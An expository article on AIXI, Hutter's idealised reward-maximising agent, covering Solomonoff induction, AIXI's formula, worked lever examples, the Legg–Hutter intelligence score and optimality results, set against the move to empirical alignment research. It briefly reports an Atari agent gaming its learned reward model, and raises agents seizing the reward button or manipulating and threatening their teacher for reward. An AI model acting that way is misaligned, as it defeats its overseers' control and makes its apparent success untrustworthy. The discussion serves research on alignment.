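# AIXI, idealised agents and the shift to empirical alignment research

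## Background: learning agents, programs as hypotheses, and two kinds of alignment research

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that would earn as much reward as possible, on average, across every world that a computer program could describe, with simpler worlds counting for more. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. No computer can run AIXI, because choosing even one action would mean running every possible program. Researchers study it as an idealised agent, with unlimited computation, to learn what perfect reasoning would do. AIXI appealed to people worried about very capable AI because they could prove theorems about it at a time when no such AI existed to experiment on.

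Most AI safety researchers have since turned to experiments on existing systems, especially language models. People disagree about how much the older theory taught these researchers and whether it still has something to offer. The dispute draws on a few ideas from reinforcement learning and the theory of computation.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on AIXI supervised by Hutter, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module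 that checks for some goal. The robot's history consists of all its actions and percepts so far.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each possible history, the action to take next (or a probability for each action). The environment is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next percept, based on the history and the latest action. It covers everything outside the agent, including the person who hands out the reward. The agent does not know which environment it is in and has to find out by acting, which makes learning harder than planning in a known environment.

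Textbooks usually assume that the environment gives the agent a state summarising everything it needs to choose well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, but adds that real systems often see only part of the state and then need memory. Leike gives the example of a shopper in a supermarket who cannot see what is missing at home. AIXI's setting drops this assumption and lets the agent use its whole history. It also drops the assumption that every mistake is reversible. An agent that loses an Atari game can start again, but a robot that drives off a cliff cannot learn from the mistake. The agent therefore has to weigh exploration (trying unfamiliar actions to see what they do) against exploitation (repeating actions that already earn reward), taking into account that some experiments may leave it unable to try again. The same basic loop underlies the training of current language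 models, in which the policy is a neural network, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

If the interaction never ends, the total reward can be infinite, and policies with infinite totals can't be ranked by total reward. The usual solution is discounting, which multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed number with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. The value of a policy is then the expected sum of discounted rewards from the current step onward. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters, and the closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more the distant future counts, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains.

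Discounting gives the agent a planning horizon without a sharp cut-off. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. This is a rule of thumb, since about 37 per cent of the total weight still lies beyond step 100. Leike defines the horizon more exactly, as the number of steps until no more than a small chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight remains. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 5$ per cent, that is 299 steps. Horizons behave differently under other schemes. An agent with a fixed lifetime counts every reward equally up to its last step and nothing afterwards. If the weights fall off as $1/t^2$, the horizon grows as the agent ages, and half of the remaining weight always lies further ahead than the agent has already lived. The horizon matters for safety because a plan that gives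 up reward now for more reward much later, such as gaining control of the reward button, is attractive only to an agent that looks far enough ahead.

### Programs as hypotheses

An agent in an unknown environment needs a way to consider many hypotheses at once, and the standard way is Bayesian updating. Each hypothesis starts with a weight, called its prior. When a new observation arrives, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It predicts by taking the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. A deterministic hypothesis drops to zero weight after one wrong prediction, while a probabilistic one only loses some weight.

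The rule doesn't specify which hypotheses to include or what weights to start from. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed including every computer program as a hypothesis and giving shorter programs more starting weight.

The phrase "every computer program" can be defined precisely using a Turing machine, a hypothetical device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write and where to move next. Such a simple machine can apparently carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a fixed procedure. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it as input. An ordinary computer is roughly a universal Turing machine with finite memory, and the description is what programmers call a program.

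Program length then gives a measure of simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists entirely of 9s, and a one-line loop prints it. The other is random, so any program that prints it has to contain more or less all of its digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal machine $U$ output it:

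$$K(x) = \min_p \{\,\mathrm{length}(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

The definition depends on the choice of $U$. Someone could design a machine with a very long string built in, so that a one-bit program prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that such machines are unnatural. Between two natural machines, they argue, there should be a short interpreter, a program that lets one run the other's programs, so the two measures of complexity differ by at most the length of an interpreter. But they concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". This gap seems tolerable for long-run prediction, but it turned out to matter much more for an agent that acts.

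To see how the weights work, suppose there are only four programs, with made-up lengths, and the data 0, 1, 0, 1 arrive one bit at a time. A program of $n$ bits starts with weight $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves its starting weight.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Share after 0 | Share after 01 | Share after 010 | Share after 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| print 0 for ever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 32/45 | out | out | out |
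| repeat 01 for ever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 8/45 | 8/13 | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| repeat 011 for ever | 6 bits | 1/64 | 4/45 | 4/13 | out | out |
| print 0101, then 1s for ever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1/45 | 1/13 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The shortest program has the most weight at first, but the second bit eliminates it. The third bit eliminates "repeat 011". The two remaining programs both fit the data perfectly, so their relative weights depend only on length. One is three bits longer, so it has an eighth of the other's weight. The prediction for the fifth bit is therefore 0, with probability 8/9. If the fifth bit is 1 instead, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one gets all the weight.

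Solomonoff induction is this procedure with all programs in place of four. The probability of seeing data that begin with $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

where the sum runs over the programs whose output starts with $x$, leaving out those that only add idle bits to the end of another. These starting beliefs are the universal prior. To get the chance that the next bit is a 1, divide $M(x1)$ by $M(x)$.

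Rathmanner and Hutter derive the weight $2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$, which favours simplicity, from a starting point that favours no program. They choose a very large length $\ell$ and give every program of exactly $\ell$ bits the same probability, $2^{-\ell}$. A program that needs only $n$ bits can be padded to $\ell$ bits in $2^{\ell-n}$ ways without changing what it does. Together, these padded copies have probability $2^{\ell-n} \times 2^{-\ell} = 2^{-n}$. Shorter programs get more weight because more of the $\ell$-bit programs are padded copies of them.

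If a program can describe the source of the data, even if the source is random, the predictions converge rapidly to the true probabilities (Hutter, 2009, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*). The expected sum of the squared errors over an infinite sequence is at most $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is the complexity of the source. However, no program can compute $M(x)$ exactly. A computer can approximate it from below by running more programs for longer, but no one can tell at any stage how close the approximation is.

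Solomonoff's predictor forecasts a sequence but does not influence it. AIXI extends the scheme to an agent that acts, using hypotheses that take actions as input and produce percepts as output.

### Alignment, by theory and by experiment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) addresses the narrower question of how to create agents that behave as their user intends. These aims conflict when the user intends harm, but both require making a capable system reliably pursue what someone meant rather than something that only resembles it.

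Agent foundations research seeks mathematical and conceptual accounts of agency in order to align very capable AI. In the essay *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes the work as reading mathematics, thinking hard and trying to prove theorems, and reports never having felt the need for an experiment. Leike's thesis contains a good example, a purely theoretical result that grew out of a collaboration with MIRI. A Bayesian agent can learn to predict the agents around it only if its hypotheses include their policies, a condition called the grain of truth. AIXI fails this condition when it interacts with other AIXIs, because it assumes a computable world and is not itself computable. Leike and the MIRI collaborators constructed a class of policies that avoids this problem, and proved that a suitable kind of agent, learning over this class, eventually plays close to an equilibrium with others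 of its kind.

Empirical alignment is alignment research that uses experiments on systems whose behaviour comes from training a neural network. Leike, as head of a team at DeepMind, also provides an example of this in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). The team trained agents on rewards from a second network, a reward model, which had learned from human feedback to recognise good behaviour. In the Atari game Hero, where shooting spiders earns points, an agent learned to stand right next to a spider, begin to fire and then turn away. The reward model counted this as a hit and gave a reward, but the spider survived, so the agent could repeat the trick. People could correct the fault by continuing to give feedback during training. The team learned this by training an agent, without having to prove anything.

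### Why start from a definition

Around 2000 nobody had a learning agent that was remotely general. Hutter started from the premise that, outside special cases, the designers of an AI system know neither the goal it will have nor the environment it will work in, so a general theory has to cope with both being unknown. Legg and Veness's *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) argued that without a precise definition of intelligence, the field could not reliably tell whether it was making progress. The measure it tried to approximate came from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which had derived it from AIXI. Leike, who came to the subject in 2012, recalled in the interview that it was unclear at the time what approach might lead to general AI. A theory that assumed very little about a system's design seemed most likely to last.

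Soares and Fallenstein backed this up with a precedent from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but trees and backtracking became the working concepts of computer chess. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an ideal solution that would supply such concepts for general intelligence. They wanted it early because a system smarter than its testers might behave well in every test and then find strategies they had not imagined.

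The chess precedent makes the case for theory look a little stronger than it is, because chess comes with complete rules and a definition of winning. Hutter himself pointed out in 2009 that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to state precisely. He hoped that AIXI supplied the missing statement. The argument from ignorance about what form general AI will take also weakens once somebody can point to the kind of system it is likely to be.

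### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether idealised agents helped alignment research comes in several forms of differing strength. A proof establishes what is true of any agent that meets its assumptions, but not whether any real system meets them. One reply to Altair's essay objects that mathematics about agents may describe nothing real until somebody checks it against humans or existing models. Thought experiments can expose a case that a definition handles badly, but they are a poor guide to how often that case would arise. Computer experiments with simplified versions of AIXI show which of its properties survive when computation is finite, at least in environments small enough for the experiments to be feasible. Observations of trained systems concern the systems people worry about, but only under test conditions, and the results may not hold for stronger models. First-hand accounts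 by researchers who changed direction are the best source on why they did so, but much weaker evidence that they were right.

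## How AIXI is defined and how it chooses an action

Hutter built AIXI in two steps in the 2000 report. He first defined an agent that already knows how likely every percept is in its environment, a distribution written $\mu$, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward. This is standard decision theory, and Hutter claimed no novelty for it. He then replaced $\mu$, which a real agent seldom knows, with a version of Solomonoff's universal prior that takes actions into account. That prior is written $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi), so the agent became AI$\xi$, or AIXI.

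### The formula from the inside out

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole definition on one line. At step $k$ the agent takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\,\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\,\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\,\max_{a_m}\,\sum_{e_m}\,\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\mathrm{length}(q)}$$

Here $a$ stands for an action, $e$ for a percept and $r$ for the reward that the percept contains. The last step the agent plans for is $m$, so $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ are all the actions and percepts from step 1 to step $m$. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, and "arg max" means "the action that makes what follows as large as possible". The formula is easiest to understand from right to left.

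Each $q$ is a program that serves as the environment, weighted as in Solomonoff induction. It must print each percept before it reads the next action, so its output can't depend on actions the agent hasn't taken yet.

These programs are deterministic, but they can still represent worlds that contain chance, because a program can carry the results of coin tosses as extra bits. A world with $n$ fair tosses becomes $2^n$ deterministic worlds, each $n$ bits longer and so with $2^{-n}$ of the weight, which is the probability of each series of results. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) describes the same device as random bits that the machine reads from its input tape. Hutter also gave a second version of $\xi$, a weighted sum over probabilistic environments, which agrees with the first up to a constant factor. Recent work tends to start from this second version. *A Model-Free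 Universal AI* (2026), for example, takes a countable class of environments, gives each a positive weight, averages them into a mixture environment, and defines AIXI as the optimal policy in that mixture.

The condition under the last sum limits it to programs that, given the actions the agent took, print exactly the percepts it has received and then print the future percepts under consideration. A single wrong percept permanently excludes a program, and AIXI has no other learning rule. The formula doesn't rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, because dividing them all by the same number wouldn't change which action comes out best.

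The square brackets contain the total reward from now until step $m$. To their left, each $\max$ represents a choice by the agent and is followed by a sum that averages over the percepts that might result. To evaluate the formula, one starts at the last step and finds the best final action for every history that could have led there. Averaging over the percepts before that action gives the value of each action at step $m-1$, and so on back to the present. This resembles Shannon's search through the tree of chess moves, except that it averages over the environment's replies, whereas a chess program assumes the opponent will make the best move.

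Looking only one step ahead is not enough. Hutter (2003) illustrates this with chess in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. If the only reward comes from winning, an agent that maximises its next reward has no reason to prefer one opening move to another. Even with a more detailed reward, such as a count of the pieces still on the board, an agent that looked only one move ahead would play very bad chess.

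With two actions and two possible percepts, the tree has four branches per step and over a million after ten steps. Worse, the end of every branch requires a sum over infinitely many programs, some of which run for ever without printing the next percept. In the 2000 report, Hutter described an algorithm that would keep revising its answer until it settled on AIXI's action, but it would be extremely slow and would not indicate when it had settled.

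Hutter called the choice of the horizon $m$ the model's only significant arbitrariness. If the agent's lifetime is known, $m$ can be its last step. Usually it isn't known, because people decide how long to run a system by looking at how well it does. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, considered discounting but disliked limiting the agent's foresight from the start. He also considered a huge fixed horizon, such as $2^{2^{16}}$. But the proof that $\xi$ comes close to the true probabilities covers only predictions that reach a short way ahead compared with the agent's age, and an agent with a huge horizon plans far beyond that. Hutter could not say whether the choice of $m$ would be a marginal issue or a central problem for any universal agent.

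### Two levers

Suppose, for example, that only two programs fit the agent's history, with lengths of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are $1/8$ and $1/32$, which become 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. The agent can pull one of two levers at each step. The left lever gives a reward of 0.6 under both programs. The right lever gives no reward under the 3-bit program and a reward of 1 under the 5-bit program.

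With one step to go, left is worth 0.6 and right is worth $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, so AIXI pulls left.

With more steps to go, pulling right also reveals which world the agent is in. A reward of 0 eliminates the 5-bit program and a reward of 1 eliminates the 3-bit program, whereas pulling left reveals nothing because both programs predict 0.6. After a 0, the agent goes back to the left lever and collects 0.6 at every remaining step. After a 1, it stays with the right lever and collects 1. Before the test, it can therefore expect $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.68$ from each later step. Over $m$ steps the two plans are worth

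$$\text{always left: } 0.6\,m \qquad\qquad \text{right once, then the better lever: } 0.2 + 0.68\,(m-1)$$

Testing the right lever lowers expected reward by 0.4 in the first step and raises it by 0.08 in each later one, so five later steps make up the loss. At a horizon of 6 steps, both plans have an expected total reward of 3.6. At 7 steps, the total is 4.2 for always pulling left and 4.28 for testing, so AIXI pulls the right lever, although by its estimate that lever will probably give no reward. With discounting, the two plans are equal at $\gamma = 5/6$, where the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is also 6.

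The agent explores because of the order in which the formula takes its maxima and averages, not because any part of the formula rewards curiosity. Suppose the formula took all the maxima first and all the averages afterwards, so that the agent had to fix its whole list of actions before seeing any percept. Each right pull would then be worth 0.2 and each left pull 0.6, so the best list would never include the right lever, however long the agent lived. The information from a right pull is valuable only because the agent can choose its second action after seeing the first reward.

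At a horizon of 10 steps the totals are as follows.

| Policy | Reward in the 3-bit world | Reward in the 5-bit world | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always left | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| always right | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| right once, then the better lever | 5.4 | 10 | 6.32 |

AIXI maximises the average in the last column, so it follows the policy in the last row. It isn't the best agent in every world, and in the 3-bit world it does worse than an agent that blindly pulls left.

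In the shorter paper of 2000, Hutter wrote that a long enough horizon or a general enough prior makes most, if not all, problems of balancing exploration against exploitation vanish. The lever example supports the mechanism, but it is an easy case because one pull settles the question and a disappointing pull loses only 0.6 in reward. Hutter seems to have been less sure later. The 2012 overview lists among its unexplored questions whether curiosity might kill AIXI and whether AIXI might need an extra reward for being curious.

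### A version that could run in principle

The 2000 report also describes AIXI*tl*, a version with limits on computation, where $t$ is the maximum number of computing steps per action and $l$ is the maximum program length in bits. Hutter first tried keeping AIXI's formula but including only environment programs within those limits. The resulting agent would be guaranteed to do well only compared with agents that search the whole tree by brute force, and Hutter pointed out that a brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly.

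AIXI*tl* therefore searches through policies instead. There are roughly $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits, and AIXI*tl* runs each one for up to $t$ steps and takes the best action suggested. Hutter compared this to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. Identifying the best suggestion is harder than generating it. The natural way to rank the suggestions is by the reward that AIXI would expect from each, but nobody can compute that.

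Hutter's solution was to have each program output an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. A program qualifies only if there is a formal proof that its estimate never exceeds the expected reward under $\xi$. Before its first action, AIXI*tl* writes out every string of a chosen length, keeps those that are valid proofs of this kind, and collects the programs they apply to. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits. Then, to choose each action, it runs all the remaining programs, sets the estimate to zero for any that have not finished after $t$ computation steps, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

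Choosing each action takes computation time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For $l = 100$ bits, or less than 13 bytes, $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$. The initial search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program, and the number of candidate strings doubles with each extra bit of proof length.

Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program within its limits that has a short enough proof. "Effectively" means that the theorem compares the ratings programs can justify, which may be lower than their actual rewards. A program that acts very well but can't prove anything about its prospects can still qualify by rating itself at zero, which is never an overestimate, but AIXI*tl* ignores it whenever another program can justify a positive rating. Hutter doubted that a program could make good decisions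 without any process of justification, but conceded that this process might not yield a provable estimate in reasonable time. A trained neural network, for example, doesn't come with a proof about its expected reward. Hutter also noted that AIXI*tl* may switch programs in the middle of a plan, and the new program may find it hard to continue, just as even a good chess player finds it hard to take over someone else's half-finished game.

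Hutter concluded that the work had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions", but admitted that this might only move the problem to a different level. The admission seems closer to the truth. AIXI*tl* shows that a computable agent can have a guarantee of this kind, but the factor $2^l$ comes from not knowing how to find good programs, which was most of the original problem. Later researchers built much cruder approximations of AIXI that could run on real computers.

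### Intelligence as an average over worlds

The weighted average in the lever table can also serve as a score for any agent. Hutter had already used it to rank agents, counting one as at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under $\xi$ is at least as high after every possible history. Legg and Hutter turned the ranking into a number in *Universal Intelligence*. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

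$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $E$ is the set of computable environments, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment's probabilities, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the policy can expect there. Legg and Hutter wanted one definition and not a family of them, so they avoided a discount rate. Instead they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

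Legg and Hutter use an example to explain why their score is an average and not a record of success. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn, giving the note to whoever says yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible person says yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who does so. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer. It also scores higher on average, because a world in which the pattern continues has a shorter program, and so carries more weight, than one in which the questioner shoots at the thirteenth note.

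The weights depend only on how complex an environment is to describe, since that is what an agent has to guess at when it chooses between hypotheses. They do not depend on how difficult it is to earn reward there. A very intricate environment can still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

AIXI has the highest possible score, provided that both AIXI and the score use the same machine, environments and treatment of reward. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the score is a weighted average of expected reward and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises that average. How informative its top score is therefore depends on how reasonable the weights are. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decision-making across a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used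 to justify the weights.

Legg and Hutter defended Occam's razor with an intelligence-test question in which the test-taker has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. This is decent evidence that people regard a preference for simplicity as intelligent, but much weaker evidence that simple worlds are more probable, which an agent acting on these weights needs to be true. Legg and Veness also noted that the score can only be approached in the limit, so turning it into a usable test is not straightforward.

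### AIXI as the top of a scale

The most prominent recent use of the score is in a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), whose authors include both Legg and Hutter. *From AGI to ASI* discusses how AI might develop after it reaches human level, and treats intelligence as a continuum with three landmarks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every domain. For example, it would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The continuum ends at Universal AI, which is defined as AIXI. Increasingly powerful systems could approach it from below but never reach it.

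Genewein and colleagues say that they don't use the score literally. The score gives them a reason to treat AGI and ASI as regions of one scale, so they don't need an exact threshold for either. It also gives them a formal limit on how efficiently any system can learn from data, which supports their point that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. The lever example shows this limit on a small scale, since even AIXI has to use a pull to find out which world it is in.

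AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing, so its counterpart is a language model's architecture together with its training procedure. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A specialised system may still do better than that AIXI on a particular benchmark, and AIXI is certain to come out ahead only as the set of tasks grows towards all computable ones. This limits how useful the scale is for judging real systems, because people care about a fairly narrow set of tasks in one world. Genewein and colleagues discuss restricting the tasks to those of human interest, but a hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

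They see a link between AIXI and current practice. Training a very large network to predict internet text can be viewed as a limited approximation of universal prediction, and planning could be added to it, much as AIXI plans with Solomonoff's predictor. They call the arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive" and acknowledge that Universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. The scale shows that nothing in the definition of intelligence makes human level a natural stopping point, but it can't show how much computation each further step would take. The known brute-force methods need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

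### What the definition leaves open

AIXI's formula treats reward as a number that arrives with each observation. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter note that they don't specify what makes the reward high or low. They count this as a strength, since the same agent can then learn to win games or solve puzzles, depending on what the environment rewards. Hutter expected the reward to come from people. The 2003 introduction explains that reward flows only from the environment to the agent because humans will eventually be the agent's environment and will want to dictate what is good. But the formula contains no humans and no intended task, so a reward for doing the job counts as much as the same reward obtained by other means. Hutter's 2012 list of questions includes whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

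One response is to let designers specify the goal directly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI so that it can maximise a utility function over whole histories, of which the sum of rewards is only one example. Some of the programs in AIXI's prior stop printing percepts, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Designers must therefore choose how to value the future after the percepts stop. Ordinary AIXI adds up rewards only for percepts that arrive, so it implicitly values that future at zero, like death.

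Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. The first safely gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With a discount that halves the weight of each step, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth $2/3$. With a general utility function, someone has to decide the value of a history that breaks off. Wyeth and Hutter argue that the missing probability can just as naturally be read as ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that it matches a real chance of death. Their extension allows other goals but doesn't specify one.

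The other open choice is the universal Turing machine $U$, which fixes the length of every program. Hutter wrote in 2000 that AIXI depends on it only slightly, and in 2012 that any reasonable machine will do. In the lever example, though, the choice of machine can change what AIXI does. On a machine that swaps the two program lengths, the world where the right lever gives a reward of 1 has weight 0.8, so AIXI pulls right at once, even with a single step to go. If the lengths are 3 and 6 bits, the horizon at which testing breaks even rises from 6 steps to 12. Each further bit in the longer program doubles that horizon, which reaches 6,144 steps at 15 bits.

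A predictor recovers from a poor choice of machine because data keep arriving and eliminate the wrong programs whatever it believes, but an agent may never collect the data that would correct it. Suppose AIXI has the original weights and always plans exactly five steps ahead. Testing the right lever then never looks worthwhile, and pulling the left one never changes the weights. If AIXI is in the 5-bit world, it will receive a reward of 0.6 per step for ever, although the right lever would give 1. A longer horizon would fix this case but not every case, since some universal priors keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes.

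## Theorems on optimality, prior beliefs and computability

Hutter defined AIXI as the agent that earns the highest average reward over all computable worlds. Anyone using such an agent would care how it performs in one particular world, and in the early 2000s Hutter proved several theorems that seemed to bear on this. Later work showed that most of these theorems reveal little about AIXI, for reasons that apply to many Bayesian agents that have to act in order to learn.

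### The early guarantees

Two years after introducing AIXI, Hutter published *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, which studies agents that maximise expected reward over a weighted mixture of environments. Such an agent is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Because every environment in the mixture has a positive weight, a policy that did so would have a higher weighted average reward than the agent, but the agent's average is already the highest possible by definition.

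In the two-lever example, always pulling right is not Pareto optimal. Over 10 steps it earns 0 in the 3-bit world and 10 in the 5-bit world, while pulling right once and then using the better lever earns 5.4 and 10. Always pulling left is Pareto optimal, because nothing else earns as much in the 3-bit world. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent and wanted a stronger condition as well.

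Balanced Pareto optimality also compares AIXI with policies that do better in some environments and worse in others. Such a policy's weighted gains over AIXI can't exceed its weighted losses. Switching from AIXI's policy to always pulling left gains 0.6 in the 3-bit world and loses 4 in the 5-bit world. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, that is a gain of 0.48 against a loss of 0.8. A policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score.

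A guarantee that did not involve weights would be more useful. Hutter called a policy self-optimising if, in whatever environment it is in, its average reward per step approaches the best possible for an agent that knew the environment from the start, as its lifetime grows. If any policy achieves this throughout a class of environments, the Bayesian agent for that class does too. One such class is the ergodic Markov decision processes, in which a state summarises everything relevant and the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

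No policy can do well in every computable environment. In one such environment, the left door leads to maximum reward forever and the right door to none, and in another the doors are swapped. The agent's first choice is irreversible and it has no evidence about which environment it is in, so no policy can do well in both.

Hutter also proved that AIXI's estimate of its own future reward converges to the true value. This convergence is on-policy, meaning it holds only for the actions AIXI takes. If AIXI has two levers and always pulls the left one, its estimate of the reward from the right-hand lever can stay wrong.

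### AIXI stops exploring

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that AIXI was once conjectured to be strongly asymptotically optimal. This means that in every computable environment, with probability 1, the gap between AIXI's expected reward and the best expected reward available from its current position shrinks to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero.

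Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI has neither property, and neither does any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments. He returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). The central idea is that such an agent eventually stops exploring, so it never finds anything it has missed up to that point.

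*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simple example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second may give a reward of 1 from some step onward, and gives 0 before then. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, 1/4 to its doing so from the start, and decreasing probabilities to later starting steps. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are weighted averages per step. Testing the second action at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for playing safe, so some early exploration is worthwhile.

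Now suppose that the agent tests the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever pay is down to 1/103. Another test would cost one step's reward, which lowers the safe value from 0.5 to 0.45, so the test is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tests again. Even if the second action starts to give reward at step 1,000, the agent keeps receiving 0.5 per step forever. Its reasoning is correct given its beliefs, which imply that another test would lower its expected reward.

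### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's result leaves open how badly AIXI can do. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that with the wrong universal prior it can do about as badly as any policy can. They scale expected future reward to lie between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.6 means a discounted average reward of 0.6 per step.

Their construction starts with any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always pull left", and any small number $\varepsilon$. It takes an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and adds a punishing world, $\nu$. For as long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ gives every percept exactly the same probability as $\xi$ does. After the first departure from $\pi$, the punishing world pays 0 for ever. A program can check for departures because $\pi$ is computable, so $\nu$ is a legitimate hypothesis. The new mixture is

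$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it qualifies as universal. Leike and Hutter call the prior behind it dogmatic.

While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict everything equally well. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number at each step, so their ratio never changes. After rescaling, the punishing world has weight

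$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+\varepsilon/2}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 0.91 however long the agent has obeyed, and the ordinary mixture has the remaining 0.09.

The agent decides whether to disobey by comparing the expected rewards of obeying and disobeying. Disobeying yields 0 from then on in the punishing world and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected reward is at most $0.91 \times 0 + 0.091 \times 1 = 0.091$. An agent that expects 0.11 from obeying therefore never disobeys. In general, the agent obeys for as long as the expected reward from obeying stays above $\varepsilon$.

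If $\pi$ is "always pull left" and the left lever pays 0.6, AIXI pulls left for ever, even if the right lever pays 1. A longer horizon made AIXI test the right lever in the earlier example, but it doesn't help here, because the possible punishment lasts as long as the horizon. A single pull of the right lever would rule out the punishing world if it paid anything, but AIXI never makes that pull.

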